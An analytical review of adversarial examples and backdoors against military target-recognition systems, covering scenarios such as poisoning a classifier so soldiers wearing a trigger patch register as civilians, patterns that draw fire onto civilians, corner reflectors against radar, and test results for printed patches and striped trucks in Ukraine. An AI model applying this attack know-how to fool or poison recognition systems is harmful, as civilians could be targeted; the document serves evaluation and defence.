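This attack also requires more technical control than most of the other scenarios. The pattern must produce a label on which the weapon fires, such as "rifle", and must keep producing it as people carry the object at various angles and distances. Civilians also have to accept the object and bring it into the weapon's view. Kwik writes that a 3D printer and a talented technical team would be enough, but the team would also need the model, or a good substitute, to design the pattern.

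An adversary might not have to plant the weakness. The final report of IARPA's research programme on backdoors, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), found that models often develop similar faults by themselves when they learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. For example, if most of the military trucks in the training pictures had canvas covers, a canvas cover could make the model more likely to label a civilian truck as military. The adversary would only have to discover this and encourage farmers to cover their loads. Farmers who already covered their loads would be in danger even without an adversary.

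Leys describes a cruder way to get a similar result. The Israeli Harpy drone searches for radar emissions and dives into their source. Leys imagines the Palestinian group Hamas putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school, so that a Harpy attacks the school and Israel appears to have fired first. The radar is real and the drone detects it correctly, so this is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. Hamas would need only a radar and access to the roof, with no knowledge of any model. Leys adds that a third party could feed a weapon false information, in which case neither side in the conflict would have planned the strike.

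The school bus in the title used by Amoroso and colleagues comes from an experiment in which a network labeled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. They warn that such errors could be catastrophic in war, because the law protects school buses in normal use. This particular error would not by itself cause a weapon to attack the bus, since an ostrich is not a target. But it could still lead to deaths if the weapon counted the civilians and civilian vehicles around a real target before attacking, because the count would leave out the bus.

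### Wasting the deployer's fire

An adversary may not care what the system hits, as long as it is not the adversary's tank. Kwik calls this an agnostic false positive. In his example, the adversary hangs inconspicuous banners over buildings so that the system spends its ammunition on them. The buildings may be blocks of flats. A swarm of drones could also waste its shots on barrels, trees or people while the adversary's column advances.

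Kwik draws a parallel with the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. He presumes that the British wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes. The British deceived people rather than software, but the case shows that a government may accept harm to civilians, even its own, to protect something else.

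This strategy requires less control than directing fire at civilians, because any label that counts as a target will do and any object can carry the pattern. The adversary can therefore pick whatever the model already tends to mislabel. Towns are convenient because they have large walls and many vehicles, and an adversary defending a town is already there. But a shot into an empty field is as wasted as a shot into a block of flats, so an adversary who cared about the residents could often place the pattern elsewhere and get the same benefit, unless the deployer's weapons were searching only the town.

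The same object can serve either purpose. Elsewhere in his article, Kwik imagines an adversary causing a system to misclassify handbags as rifles near a market to draw fire away from its own soldiers. The shoppers are in the same danger whether the adversary wants to kill them or only to protect its soldiers, although the distinction matters for legal responsibility.

### Hiding one's own forces

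A false-negative strategy protects the adversary's soldiers and equipment. Soldiers might wear patches on their uniforms that stop the system from detecting them, then walk up to an autonomous tank and destroy or capture it. Alhajjar's examples are an explosive device that a system labels as a rock and a fighter jet that it labels as a bird. The immediate harm is mostly to the deployer's forces, although an undetected explosive on a road endangers everyone who uses the road.

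An attacker who only wants to hide a target needs the recognition system to give it any wrong label. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on a system that uses images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a picture of the ground as the radar moves. The attacker places corner reflectors, metal corners that send radar waves straight back, on the target and the ground around it. The attacker does not need to know the radar's viewing angle in advance, but does need to know its technical specifications and, in the basic version, the complete recognition model. The attack counts as successful even if the system labels one military vehicle as another, so a successful attack might not save the vehicle from a strike.

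Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, used a commercial wargame to estimate how much hiding a target might help its defenders. In the game, one side sends a reconnaissance drone and F-35 fighters against an airfield. Chen simulated the effect of adversarial patterns by lowering the target's recognisability from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, without testing an actual pattern. At full recognisability, the drone detected the target in 1 second, and the raid succeeded in about 6 minutes with no losses. At the lowered recognisability, detection took 358 seconds and the drone had to approach to about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres), where air defences shot it down. The attacking side lost four aircraft and gave up after about 31 minutes. The result shows how much a side that relies on automatic recognition can lose when recognition fails, but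 it is not evidence that an adversarial pattern would cause that failure.

Some versions of the strategy require the system to output one particular label. In the scenario that gives Kwik's article its title, the adversary poisons a system so that it classifies everyone in sunglasses as a civilian, and then issues sunglasses to its soldiers. In a variant, the system labels them as Red Cross staff. In IARPA's example, a backdoor makes a classifier treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Sunglasses would be a poor trigger by IARPA's standard of rarity, because so many soldiers wear them that testers could find the error by accident. Testers would be less likely to discover a patch that the adversary issues on the morning of an attack.

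The adversary may not know what effect its attack has had. Kwik observes that it usually can't see the system's output and learns only that the weapon is not firing at its soldiers. It may think it has made them invisible to the system when the system is reporting them as civilians.

Kwik also counts inventing civilians as a false-negative strategy. Some weapons might be designed to cancel an attack if there are too many civilians around the target. The adversary could then protect a military compound by making the system report dozens of civilians on its roof. This requires exact control, because the system must report enough people and label them as protected. In the closest experiment, Chan and colleagues used their chessboard trigger to make detectors report people who were not there. The detectors labelled them only as "person", which a military system might not count as a civilian.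 If it counted people at a military compound as fighters, the trick could make the compound a more attractive target.

### Making the system unreliable

The least demanding strategy is what Kwik calls random drop, in which the adversary is satisfied with any error. He compares it to using smoke to blind a laser-guided bomb. The bomb may still hit its target, or it may land in a field or a populated area, and the side that made the smoke has little control over where it lands. Who is harmed therefore depends on where the deployer is using the system. Kwik gives the example of an automatic weapon that protects convoys against ambushes. If the manipulation lowers its accuracy in towns, the adversary can expect it to shoot civilians, even without knowing when or where.

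The adversary benefits from every missed target and wasted shot, but its main aim may be to make the deployer stop trusting the system and switch it off. The effect on civilians would then depend on what replaces it. Soldiers who check each target at close range might make fewer mistakes, while unguided artillery would probably kill more people.

Adversarial examples can also mislead people who never use the weapon. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2020, worries less about direct attacks on a weapon's decisions than about attacks on the software that analyses surveillance data for commanders. If adversarial examples give commanders a false understanding of the situation, even a careful commander's sound decision can lead to the wrong strike. Danks also notes that armed forces find these technologies most attractive in areas that the enemy controls or contests, where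 the enemy has the most influence over what the sensors detect.

An adversary who wants to kill civilians with someone else's weapon needs the most control, over both the label the system assigns and the people who carry the adversarial pattern. One who is merely indifferent to civilian deaths needs much less, and may therefore be the more common danger.

### What a pattern does to the false alarms

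A better system on the road from the first section, which carries 1,000 civilian and 10 military vehicles a day, might detect 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly report 1% of the civilian ones as military. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The system would give 9 correct alerts and 10 false alarms a day, so just over half of its alerts would be for civilian vehicles even without an adversary.

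Now suppose that 50 of the civilian vehicles carry a pattern that raises their false-positive rate to 40%. The expected number of false alarms is

$$950 \times 0.01 + 50 \times 0.40 = 9.5 + 20 = 29.5$$

There are still 9 correct alerts, so more than three in four alerts are now for civilian vehicles. The 50 vehicles with the pattern are 40 times as likely as before to set off an alert, and they account for about two thirds of the false alarms. The risk to the other 950 is unchanged. The false-positive rate over all civilian vehicles rises only from 1% to about 3%, so a deployer who watched only that figure might blame dust or bad light.

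### When soldiers pass as civilians

Hiding soldiers can endanger civilians later, even though it does not direct a weapon at anyone. Kwik makes a related point about perfidy, the legal term for feigning protected status, which he says undermines legal protections. A "civilian" label protects real civilians only while the deployer trusts it. If enemy trucks keep getting through under that label, the deployer can lower the threshold for reporting a target or stop treating the label as a reason to hold fire. No experiment in this literature measures how commanders would react.

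Suppose the adversary puts a pattern on its 10 trucks but not on civilian vehicles, and the system now detects only 3 of the trucks. The deployer lowers the detection threshold until the system detects 7. If the lower threshold also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, the system will report 50 civilian vehicles a day as military.

| Case (invented figures) | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
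|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| Pattern on 50 civilian vehicles | 9 | 29.5 | 77% |
| Pattern on the 10 military trucks | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| The same, after the deployer lowers the threshold | 7 | 50 | 88% |

In this example, the deployer changes the threshold in response to hidden trucks, which causes 40 extra false alarms, twice as many as the pattern on civilian vehicles. A different system might need a smaller change. But any change that pushed the false-positive rate above about 3% would cause more false alarms than the 50 patterned vehicles did, and any civilian vehicle on the road could trigger one.

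Whether a deployer should distrust the civilian label depends on how many civilians there are. With the trucks hidden and the old threshold in place, the system passes 997 vehicles as harmless, of which 7 are military. The label is still right more than 99% of the time, so a deployer would be wrong to stop believing it. Near the front, where there might be only 20 civilian vehicles on the road, the system would pass about 27 vehicles, and about a quarter would be military. Distrust would be much more reasonable there, and it would affect the few civilians who had not been able to leave.

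A known trick can also put suspicion on particular people. If the deployer discovers that enemy soldiers are using sunglasses to pass as civilians, it may tell its operators to ignore the civilian label for anyone who wears them, including real civilians. Attackers could also make the system detect civilians who aren't there. A commander who has called off three strikes because of such false detections may go ahead with a fourth when real civilians are present.

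## How well do these attacks work on military and aerial imagery?

Nearly all experiments with aerial or military images measure how often an attack hides a vehicle or person from the detector. In some, researchers digitally paste a pattern into an existing image. In others they photograph toy cars, and in a few they put a printed pattern on a real car and film it from above. Attacks often work less well outdoors, where the attacker can't control the light or the camera's position.

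### RAND's tests with images

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an early study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. Software analyses the data, and people check what it detects. The enemy can hide the asset or set out decoys to swamp the reviewers with false positives. The team's main finding was that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. However, the team tested only hiding, because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference, so the finding does not cover decoys.

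The first experiment measured how much the attacker needs to know. The team trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cars, trucks, ships and dogs. The network classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then altered 10,000 pictures with the fast gradient sign method, using either the network itself or a substitute to calculate the changes.

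| What the attacker has | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the model (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so even the black-box attack left the network little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so uniform that the attacker's substitute network closely resembled the original. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. The attacker in this test could change every pixel, and the figures count all errors equally, whether a ship is labelled as a dog or a car as a truck.

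The team tried two countermeasures on the same pictures. One was to keep spare models in case the enemy stole the first. This meant dividing the training data, and three models trained on a third of the data each were only 10–12% accurate under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. The other was to scramble the pixels before classification, which made the attacks much less effective but cut the network's accuracy on images that had not been attacked by 20%.

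For the outdoor test, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler through high desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three detectors when pasted into images by computer, but the printed patches worked only from low heights. At 100 feet (30 metres), for example, they made detectors draw boxes around parts of the Jeep as if it were two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and the detectors found the Jeep as before. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reported that printed patches failed in the desert, but it shares authors with the RAND study and should not count as independent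 confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic surveillance distances an adversary would need patches at least the size of a football field, which rules out moving vehicles. That estimate depends heavily on the lens. For a camera looking straight down from height $d$, an object of length $L$ covers

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 711$, the value for a typical small drone camera, a patch 2 metres wide covers about 36 pixels from 40 metres and 24 from 60 metres. From 25,000 feet (7,600 metres), it would cover a fifth of a pixel. But a car would then cover less than half a pixel, so no detector could find it either. A surveillance aircraft carries a far longer lens, which enlarges the car and the patch equally. The limit of 100 feet therefore belongs to RAND's camera and patches. The more general lesson is that a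 detector can recognise a vehicle by its outline after the fine detail of a pattern has blurred away.

### Radar and infrared

Radar images have to be manipulated differently, because ink does not change the radar echo. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors one foot (30 centimetres) wide, which are cheap and portable and can look as bright on a radar image as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. The team trained a detector to find and name ten types of vehicle in images made by pasting radar pictures of military vehicles into wider scenes. The detector's mean average precision was 57%, but it fell to 32% with a simulated reflector in the middle of each vehicle. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its precision back up to 56%.

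The team concludes that reflectors are a poor tactic because the defender can retrain the detector and the bright spots draw attention. But the defender would have to notice the attack before retraining, and retraining might create a new weakness. A detector that learns to find vehicles underneath reflectors could start to treat a reflector as a sign of a vehicle, and the study reports no test of the retrained model on reflectors with nothing beneath them. The original model did pass a similar test. Its score stayed at 57% when the team scattered reflectors at random, and many confident false detections would probably have lowered it.

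The radar score falls both when the detector misses a vehicle and when it finds one but labels it as the wrong type, and the study does not separate the two errors. The difference matters greatly for civilians. If an attack makes a system with ten military classes confuse one type with another, the wrong label is still military. Such a detector also has no label for a civilian lorry, so it must either report nothing or label the lorry as one of the ten military types. The published classifiers that exceed 99% accuracy on the same vehicles have an easier task, because they receive small images with the vehicle already centred.

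When RAND published its study, researchers had attacked these radar classifiers only by changing the image data. The reflector attack in *SAIPAS* came later. An adversary who tracks the radar very accurately can also add false information anywhere in the image by using a transmitter that records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method can deceive a human analyst as well as software, so it exploits the radar rather than the neural network.

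None of the patch and clothing tests in this section used a thermal camera. A thermal image depends much more on a surface's temperature and material than on its printed colour. An infrared pattern would therefore need warm and cool areas, or materials that emit heat differently. It would also have to work at long ranges, where the detector that Safdar and colleagues tested was unreliable even without an attack.

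### Speech and the combination of sensors

For the third sensor, the RAND team attacked software that identifies speakers in intercepted recordings. The software recognised the speaker in 82% of clean Mandarin clips. An adversarial version of the clips lowered this to 70%, while ordinary static lowered it to 56% and a slight reduction in the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The simpler methods would therefore work better for an enemy who wanted to hide a voice. In the study's only example of a chosen false output, the team altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward". When the team sent recordings over a real radio link, even the unaltered ones arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe.

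Zhang and colleagues consider combining sensors the most promising defense, because a printed patch over a target would not fool radar or a system that intercepts radio traffic. They wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, but there are now attacks on detectors that combine visible and infrared images. They also warn against settling disagreements between sensors by majority vote. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify the woman, who was pushing a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The team recommends software that keeps tracking an object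 even when its label changes.

A rule for combining sensors that makes it harder to hide a target also makes it easier to create a false one. If the system reports a target when any sensor detects one, the enemy must fool every sensor to hide a tank but only one to create a false tank. If all sensors must agree, the enemy can hide a tank by fooling one sensor but must fool them all to create a false one. RAND's scenario assumes the deployer is mainly worried about missing the target.

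### Printed patches over a street and a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had better results outdoors than the RAND team. They put printed patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack worked against an aerial car detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, describe a test of the same design in more detail. It used three cars, filmed from the height of a ten-storey building (about 40 metres) and from a drone at about 60 metres, for 7,351 frames in all. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, so the numbers may come from the earlier experiment, and the two papers may be one piece of evidence.

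The attackers had complete knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3. They placed either a patterned sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof or patterned strips 3.2 metres long on the ground around it. The table shows how much each pattern lowered the detector's score for the presence of an object.

| Pattern | Added by computer | Printed, street (40 m) | Printed, car park (60 m) |
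|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 73% lower | 66–80% lower | 25–79% lower |
| Strips around the car | 86% lower | 25–57% lower | – |

The strips worked better than the roof sheet in tests on the computer, but worse on the ground. Woo and Lee suggest that a strip depends on its exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt it, while a roof sheet moves with the car. Seen from above the street, the roof sheet still worked even when the car was moving. This contradicts any general claim that printed patches fail when viewed from more than 30 metres up.

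An attack can lower a detector's score for a car without hiding the car. If the detector normally gives a car 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a 75% reduction brings the average score down to about 0.23, and the detector would miss the car in most frames. With a 25% reduction, the average is still about 0.68, and the detector would report the car in many frames. Both reductions are within the range for the roof sheet at the car park, so the same method could succeed or fail depending on the car and the light.

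### How much of the effect comes from the pattern?

A sheet on a car's roof covers part of the car whatever is printed on it, so Woo and Lee also tested a sheet of random colours on the computer. The designed sheet cut the detector's score by 73%, and the random one cut it by 29%. Mean average precision fell from 56% on clean images to 20% with the random sheet and 6% with the designed one, so the random sheet alone caused 36 of the 50 percentage points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the designed patterns, which for the roof sheet is true of the score but not of mean average precision.

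Their finding on weather also depends on the measure used. They report that simulating rain, fog and snow during design made the patches less effective, and the scores support this. But patches designed with weather lowered precision further in every comparison, for example to 4% instead of 6% for the roof sheet. The paper does not settle whether an attacker should design for bad weather.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared an adversarial decal with an ordinary one of the same size. They placed the decals, each 2 metres wide, on the flat upper surfaces of vehicles in a simulated city, seen from 19 to 63 metres. With the adversarial decal, four detectors missed between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had found without a decal. With the ordinary decal, they missed between 1.1% and 4.9%. The adversarial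 pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points, although the attackers had a full copy of one of the four detectors. This comparison is the paper's main strength, because without it the pattern would seem to have caused the entire loss.

Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable than those that draw boxes. The worst of them lost up to 77% of the vehicles with the designed decal and 17% with the ordinary one. Against another of these models, which the attackers had full knowledge of, success in near-vertical views fell from 69% below 30 metres to 4% above 50 metres. Success also depended on the camera angle, falling from 29% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. An object on the roof sometimes helped the model. With a plain grey square, it outlined a box truck more accurately in 96% of views, because the bare roof had given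 it little to recognise.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what a printer can reproduce. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. A patch designed within these limits worked better than an unrestricted one against three of the six pixel-labelling models with fixed classes, and worse against two of the four detectors, so dull ink does not reliably protect against these attacks. Which colours the printer could reproduce mattered more than how many or how vivid they were. Three palettes that matched in number, brightness and vividness but differed in hue gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%.

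Another experiment explains why digital examples can look impressive. The researchers designed a separate printable patch for each of 24 views, and every patch succeeded against its own view. A single patch designed for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded in 10 of the 24. The individual patches also erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 3% for the shared patch. An adversary who paints a truck's roof needs one pattern that works from every view, as the shared patch had to, because the roof can't be repainted for each frame of video.

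### Scale models, light and clothing

Shrestha and colleagues then printed their decal and photographed it on two die-cast vehicles, at distances chosen to imitate a drone's view. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. Zero successes in 21 attempts do not mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate still compatible with this result at the 95% level is

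$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time ($0.879^{21}$). The photographs also came from only seven camera positions, so they carry less information than 21 independent tests. The result therefore cannot show that printing defeated the attack. The researchers say that their limit should not be cited as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

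Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, used a toy car as well but covered it with camouflage instead of a single decal. Their method builds a digital model of the car that keeps its surface colour separate from the light falling on it, so they can test a pattern under many kinds of lighting. Earlier methods minimised the attack's average loss, which is high where the detector still finds the car. Lou and colleagues minimise

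$$J = \tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss under condition $i$ and $\tau$ sets how strongly the worst cases count. With $\tau = 1$ and two conditions with losses of 3 and 1, the first receives 88% of the weight in the next adjustment, instead of half. The search therefore concentrates on the views and lighting in which the camouflage still fails.

Camouflage on a 1:24 model of an Audi cut YOLOv3's average precision from 91% to 28%. Precision was 30% in strong light, 18% in normal light and 36% in low light. An older method cut it to 23% in normal light but only to 82% in low light, so testing in only one lighting condition can be badly misleading. The results are useful evidence about lighting, but the camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to roughly 5 to 12 metres from a real car, and few surveillance drones come that close.

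Clothing is harder to design than vehicle camouflage because fabric folds and people change posture. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated patterns in military colours and tested them on computer models of moving people. The patterns succeeded in 93% of cases against the detector they were designed for, and in 40% to 96% of cases against other detectors. Without training at several image sizes, success against the original detector fell to 59%. The researchers then printed the pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed a wearer outdoors from a drone. They describe the physical performance as strong and stable, but one wearer is a small basis for a general claim. The design process covered camera angles of 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 100 metres away would be about 32 metres up, so the clothing was not designed for a drone directly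 overhead.

### Models that use text

Some newer detectors find whatever object a user describes in words, so a deployer can look for new kinds of target without retraining. Lou and colleagues tested their simulated camouflage on one of these, GLIP, and on DINO, another detector trained on large image collections. They had designed the camouflage on YOLOv3, whose average precision in the simulation fell from 53% to 2%. GLIP's fell from 94% to 67% and DINO's from 90% to 74%. The camouflage had a much weaker effect on these two detectors, which still found most of the cars, although Lou and colleagues present the results as proof that the attack compromises even the most advanced systems.

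Shrestha and colleagues tested CLIPSeg, which marks the pixels that match a phrase. Given the phrase "a car", it lost 43% to 56% of the vehicles with the designed decals and 33% of those with an ordinary decal. Given "a vehicle seen from above", it located no vehicles well enough to count, even in clean images. The wording of a request can therefore reduce performance more than the attack does. Neither paper tested the larger models that answer questions about images in full sentences.

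### What the tests imply for false targets

None of the experiments above measured how often a manipulated civilian object received a military label. Most could not have, because their detectors had general classes such as "car" and "person" and no military ones. The closest case in the RAND study was accidental. One of its three detectors was trained on drone images of a Humvee, a US military vehicle. In the published sample output, this detector labels a Jeep, a civilian model, as a Humvee, though no patch is visible. The same label on a farmer's Jeep would be a false positive, but the researchers counted it as a correct detection because the Jeep stood in for a military target and they wanted to know only whether the software could find it.

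Yan and colleagues also count their attack as successful whether the detector misses the person or labels the person as something else, and they do not report which other labels appeared. The new label makes little difference to a soldier who wants to hide, but it would matter a great deal to a civilian in the same clothes whether that label was "tree" or "vehicle".

Some of the obstacles RAND found are smaller for an adversary who wants to create a false target. A patch the size of a football field is too big for a truck but could fit on a warehouse roof or in a field, and the adversary can choose a place the deployer's drones often watch. Other obstacles are greater, because the pattern must produce one particular label and still work from a distance. In RAND's scenario, people also review every detection, and they would see a painted roof in the image.

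Another advantage for the defender, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that false positives provide examples for retraining the software immediately, while a hidden target leaves nothing to notice. But someone has to recognise the false positives as false. A reviewer can do this before a strike, whereas an autonomous weapon might fire at the first ones before anyone recognises the error.

### What video adds

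Even a very good patch fails occasionally, and video gives the detector many chances. If a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames per second, the average time between correct detections is

$$\frac{1}{30 \times (1 - 0.99)} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough for good software to track the vehicle. Over 10 seconds, or 300 frames, the chance of at least one correct detection is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, about 95%. Both figures assume errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as the researchers state in a note.

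Raising an alert on a single frame is a good way to find hidden tanks, but by the same arithmetic it would also flag many civilian trucks. If the software wrongly labels a civilian truck as military in 1% of frames, a truck that stays in view for 10 seconds has a 95% chance of triggering an alert.

The obvious remedy is to require agreement, for example five frames in a row. With independent errors, the chance that five given frames are all wrong is $0.01^5$, or one in 10 billion. Whether this helps depends on how the errors are distributed. In another invented case, the software mislabels 1 truck in 100, but does so in every frame. Its error rate per frame is still 1%. For 1,000 civilian trucks a day, each in view for 10 seconds, the expected numbers of trucks that set off a false alert are:

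| Rule for an alert | Errors independent between frames | Same trucks always mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 951 | 10 |
| Five frames in a row | 0.00003 | 10 |

Requiring agreement between frames removes almost every false alert in the first case and none in the second. An adversarial pattern resembles the second case because it stays on the object and affects successive frames. In the weakest of the driving tests by Zhao and colleagues, the stop-sign poster produced its false label in 63% of frames. Even at that rate, a majority vote over 30 frames would confirm the false sign about nine times in ten if the frames were independent. When the false label appears in more than half the frames, adding frames makes a majority vote more likely to confirm it.

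Most real video lies between these extremes. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when the software averages over them. At a correlation of 0.9, the 30 frames in a second of video count as 1.1 frames. At 0.1, they count as 7.7, and no number of further frames can bring the total above 10.

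The photographs of the die-cast vehicles suggest that failures cluster by viewpoint. The decal lowered the detector's confidence by 0.15 on average from one of the seven camera positions and barely changed it from the other six. RAND's patches worked from low heights and failed from greater ones, so a drone that hovered low might miss the Jeep for far longer than 3.3 seconds. A false target could also persist for as long as the drone stayed in place. Images from another height or angle would add more independent evidence than another minute of images from the same spot, but the drone would have to move to a view in which the pattern no longer works. Descending might not help, because the simulated roof decal, like the stop-sign poster, worked best at close range.

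## What is known from actual wars and military trials?

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted with black and white stripes began to appear on social media. The stripes are the clearest attempt so far to confuse recognition software in a war, but they were meant to hide the trucks, and nobody has published measurements of how well they work. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which deceiving a recognition model led to an attack on civilians or friendly forces. Several armed forces have killed civilians or friendly troops by mistake, but for other reasons.

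### Striped trucks in occupied Ukraine

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, one with fairly straight, zebra-like stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. The British navy used the name "dazzle" for the clashing shapes it painted on ships in the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading.

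Russian military bloggers say the "zebra" camouflage painted on Russian trucks in Ukraine is meant to confuse Ukrainian drones, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a report by the broadcaster France 24 reprinted by Modern Ghana. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that this was almost certainly the reason. One blogger named the Hornet, a cheap American-made attack drone that costs $6,000 according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

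Ukraine uses Hornets and other small drones against supply trucks far behind the front. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says the drones can reach targets up to 250 kilometres away. Ukrainian units divide a road into sections and send drones to hunt along them, and intelligence staff tell the units which types of vehicle and cargo to look for. The officer says the software can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that his corps leaves the decision to a person. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, also told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, but both statements come from the Ukrainian side.

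The paint might stop the software from alerting the operator to a truck, or make the drone lose the truck during the final dive, which the software can steer by itself. Newdick presumes that the Russians are mainly trying to avoid detection during the search.

A rough calculation suggests the dive may matter more. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says Hornets usually fly about 200 metres above the road. Suppose a Hornet has the typical small-drone camera from the previous section, with a focal length of 711 pixels, and looks straight down at a truck 8 metres long with stripes 30 centimetres wide. From 200 metres, the truck would cover about 28 pixels and each stripe about one, so the stripes would partly blur into grey. From 50 metres, each stripe would cover about four pixels and stand out clearly.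 A better camera would show the stripes from farther away, and even a blurred truck would look paler than the dark green trucks the software has learned to recognise.

Outside experts disagree about how much the paint will help. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training pictures would certainly affect a detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the tactic may be more effective than many people realise. But he expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern.

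Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, said its effect would depend on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. One of the Russian bloggers doubted it would have any effect on modern algorithms. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, expected little effect on a human operator, who might not notice the stripes on a thermal image.

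Neither side has published figures that would settle this. The Azov officer says that no Russian tactic has yet protected the supply trucks effectively, but the countermeasures he describes are nets and men with shotguns, not paint. Brave1's spokesman declined to discuss specifics with RFE/RL but said that both sides were adapting. A Brave1 spokesman said that Ukraine was adapting faster, according to an Economist article that Infobae carries in Spanish translation.

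Judging the paint from photographs of burned striped trucks would also require knowing how many striped trucks were on the roads. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg. Suppose that 5% of the trucks had stripes. About 6 or 7 of the 130 strikes would hit striped trucks if the paint did nothing, and about 3 if it halved the risk. But even if the paint did nothing, there would be 3 or fewer such hits about 11% of the time by chance, so a month of such data could easily mislead either side.

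### Unfamiliar or adversarial?

The Economist's article compares the stripes to adversarial examples such as the 3D-printed turtle. Humphreys says instead that they push the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they cause a distribution shift. Both descriptions can be correct, because if the Russians painted the trucks to make a model fail, and it does fail, the trucks are also adversarial examples in the broad sense.

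There is no public evidence, however, that the Russian army optimised its pattern against a model, as the turtle's makers did. Soldiers could have painted the stripes without knowing which model the Hornet runs, and the bloggers' explanation could still be correct.

An optimised pattern can push the model towards a particular wrong label, but the effect of improvised stripes is left to chance. The detector may miss the truck, label it as another kind of vehicle, or still recognise it. Retraining on striped trucks should also work better against improvised stripes than against an adversary who can obtain the new model and search for its next weakness.

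To find out whether the pattern itself matters, a tester could photograph the same truck in its usual green, in plain white, in random stripes and in the Russian pattern. If random stripes worked as well as the Russian ones, unfamiliarity would be enough to explain the effect. This is a realistic possibility, because a random sheet on a car's roof caused much of the drop in a detector's precision in the aerial tests.

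### The other traffic on the road

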